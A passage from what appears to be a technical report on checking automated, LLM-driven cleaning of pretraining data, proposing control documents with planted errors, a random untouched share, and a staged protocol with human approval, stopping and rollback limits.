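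Token counts need almost no compute, and in DataEvolve they would have shown the heavy losses from the high-quality medicine data. They don't reveal rewriting, but the operator can check for it by running the same classifier before and after cleaning and comparing how many pages it labels informal. The operator can also count particular words. If "may" makes up one token in 1,000, it appears about 10,000 times in 10,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each. A 5% increase after cleaning would add 500 uses, a change far too small to notice in the corpus's entropy.

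A language model can read samples of original and cleaned pages and propose differences to count, for example that the cleaned pages address the reader less often. Another model then checks each proposal on new pages that aren't labeled as original or cleaned. If the first model proposes 20 differences and none is real, on average one will still pass a test at the usual 5% significance level. Testing each proposal at 0.25% instead would keep the chance of any false finding to about 5%. Mi and colleagues report no comparison of this kind, so its value for a cleaned corpus is unknown.

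### Control documents

A *control document* is a page for which someone has worked out the correct result in advance. Some controls are clean pages that the cleaner should return unchanged. They catch the needless edits that DataEvolve's judge may reward. The most useful clean pages look as if they break a rule, such as a recall notice that has to name a brand, a patient leaflet headed "Key points", or a sound proof in chatty prose.

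Other controls contain planted errors. Software takes a clean page d and adds a cookie notice, say, or repeats a paragraph, which gives a faulty page e(d). A perfect cleaner would restore the original:

f(e(d), s) = d.

The software can check directly whether a rule set removes planted errors and leaves clean pages intact, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Testing both catches rule sets that delete too much, which may remove every planted error but will damage clean pages, as well as rule sets that do nothing, which will miss the errors.

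The evidence for planting errors as a check comes mostly from tables. Bendinelli and colleagues added 10 days to hotel bookings, and they could tell that every agent had missed the error only because they had planted it. For web text, control documents are a reasonable but untested proposal, and they reveal only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. If the designer sees the results every round, it may fit the rules to the control documents, so the operator should hold half of them back for the final check.

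### Keeping a random share

AutoData's best programs fill a third or more of each selection with random documents. This safeguard, which nobody asked for, limits how far the scoring rules can change the mix. If informal pages make up 10% of the corpus, they will make up at least about 3.3% of a selection that is one-third random, and at least about 5% of one that is half random, even if the rules reject every informal page.

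The random documents also provide a comparison group. They make up a third of AutoData's selection, or 4.8 million documents, which is enough to show in detail how the rules have changed the rest.

Weco didn't test the same programs without their random share, so it is unclear whether that share improved the trained models. The search may have favoured it only because the validation text came from the same corpus.

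A cleaning loop could do something similar by leaving a third of its pages raw. In the earlier example, where ten rounds of rules removed 40% of informal pages, the loss would fall to 27%. But if one page in five had clutter, about one in 15 pages in the final corpus would still have it. Making only safe deletions in that third, such as removing page tags, might be a better compromise.

### A protocol for one category

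These safeguards could work together in a category such as DataEvolve's high-quality medicine, which has 52 billion tokens, or about 52 million pages of 1,000 tokens each. Nobody has tested the protocol below as a whole, and its limits are matters of judgement. First, a person divides the category into ten subgroups, such as patient leaflets, drug information and trial reports.

| Stage | Sample | Limit |
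|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 200 pairs that two people have rated, 40 of them damaged | The judge notices at least 32 of the 40 |
| Every round | The new and current rule sets on the same 50 new pages | The new one takes over only if it leads by more than one standard error |
| Every fifth round | 150 clean controls, 150 planted errors and the calibration set | No changed facts, at least 120 errors repaired, average calibration rating within 0.2 points of the first run |
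| Choosing a winner | The best three rule sets and the first draft on the same 500 new pages, 50 from each subgroup | The winner leads the first draft by at least two standard errors |
| Final check | A person reads 500 other random pages, and the cleaner processes 300 unused controls | At most two damaged pages, and the same limits for controls |
| Pilot | 1.5% of the category, about 780,000 pages | No subgroup loses over 10 percentage points more than average, and informal pages fall by at most 5% |

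Rating the current rule set again every round prevents one lucky score from blocking later improvements. If the difference between the two ratings of a page has a standard deviation of 1 point, a revision that is truly 0.2 points better would replace the current rule set about two thirds of the time, and one of equal quality would replace it 16% of the time. The comparison with the first draft shows whether the later rounds were worth running. When the judge compares finalists, it should weight each subgroup by its share of the category.

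The limit of two damaged pages in 500 separates good rule sets from bad ones fairly well. A rule set that damages 2% of pages would pass only 0.3% of the time, one that damages 1% would pass 12% of the time, and one that damages 0.1% would pass 99% of the time. These figures assume the reader notices all the damage.

If the pilot loses 44% of its tokens, as this category did in DataEvolve, about 0.44 billion remain, enough to train a model of the size AutoData used. The operator can train four copies on cleaned pages and four on raw pages, which takes about 80 GPU-minutes, and compare how well they predict clean text from each subgroup. If the models trained on cleaned pages predict informal text less well, a person should investigate before the full run. Small models can give misleading rankings, so the operator shouldn't rely on this test alone.

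Over 30 rounds, the judge would rate about 7,200 pairs, nearly five times as many as in DataEvolve. The cleaner would process about 8,400 pages before the pilot, fewer than DataEvolve's 15,000 because it would clean only pages that someone checks.

People's time is the larger cost. At two minutes per rating or page read and three minutes per clean control, one category would take about 45 hours. The 1,053 data subsets in *No Second Run* would take about 47,000 hours. A developer with that many subsets would have to share controls between similar categories and use the full protocol only for the largest or riskiest ones.

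#### Approval, stopping and rollback

A person must approve the subgroups and controls before the loop starts. A person must also approve the full cleaning run, any change to the judge, and any instruction that changes wording or certainty, such as the medical rule that adds "may" to claims without a source. Routine deletions need no approval, which puts the protocol close to level L3 on the ZGCM-1 scale.

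Every tenth round, the judge compares the current rule set with the one from ten rounds earlier on 200 new pages. In round ten, it uses the first draft as the earlier set. The loop stops if the current set's lead is less than two standard errors (0.14 points under the same assumption) or after 30 rounds. It stops immediately if a frozen file changes or the average calibration rating moves by more than 0.2 points. If a clean control loses a fact, the loop returns to the last rule set that passed.

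The operator does the full run in batches of 10% and repeats the subgroup counts after each batch. If a count exceeds its limit, cleaning stops and a person reads the edits that caused it. Suppose they trace the problem to the instruction that adds "may", which, according to the log, changed 6 million of the 52 million pages. The operator removes the instruction, restores those 6 million pages from the originals and cleans them again.
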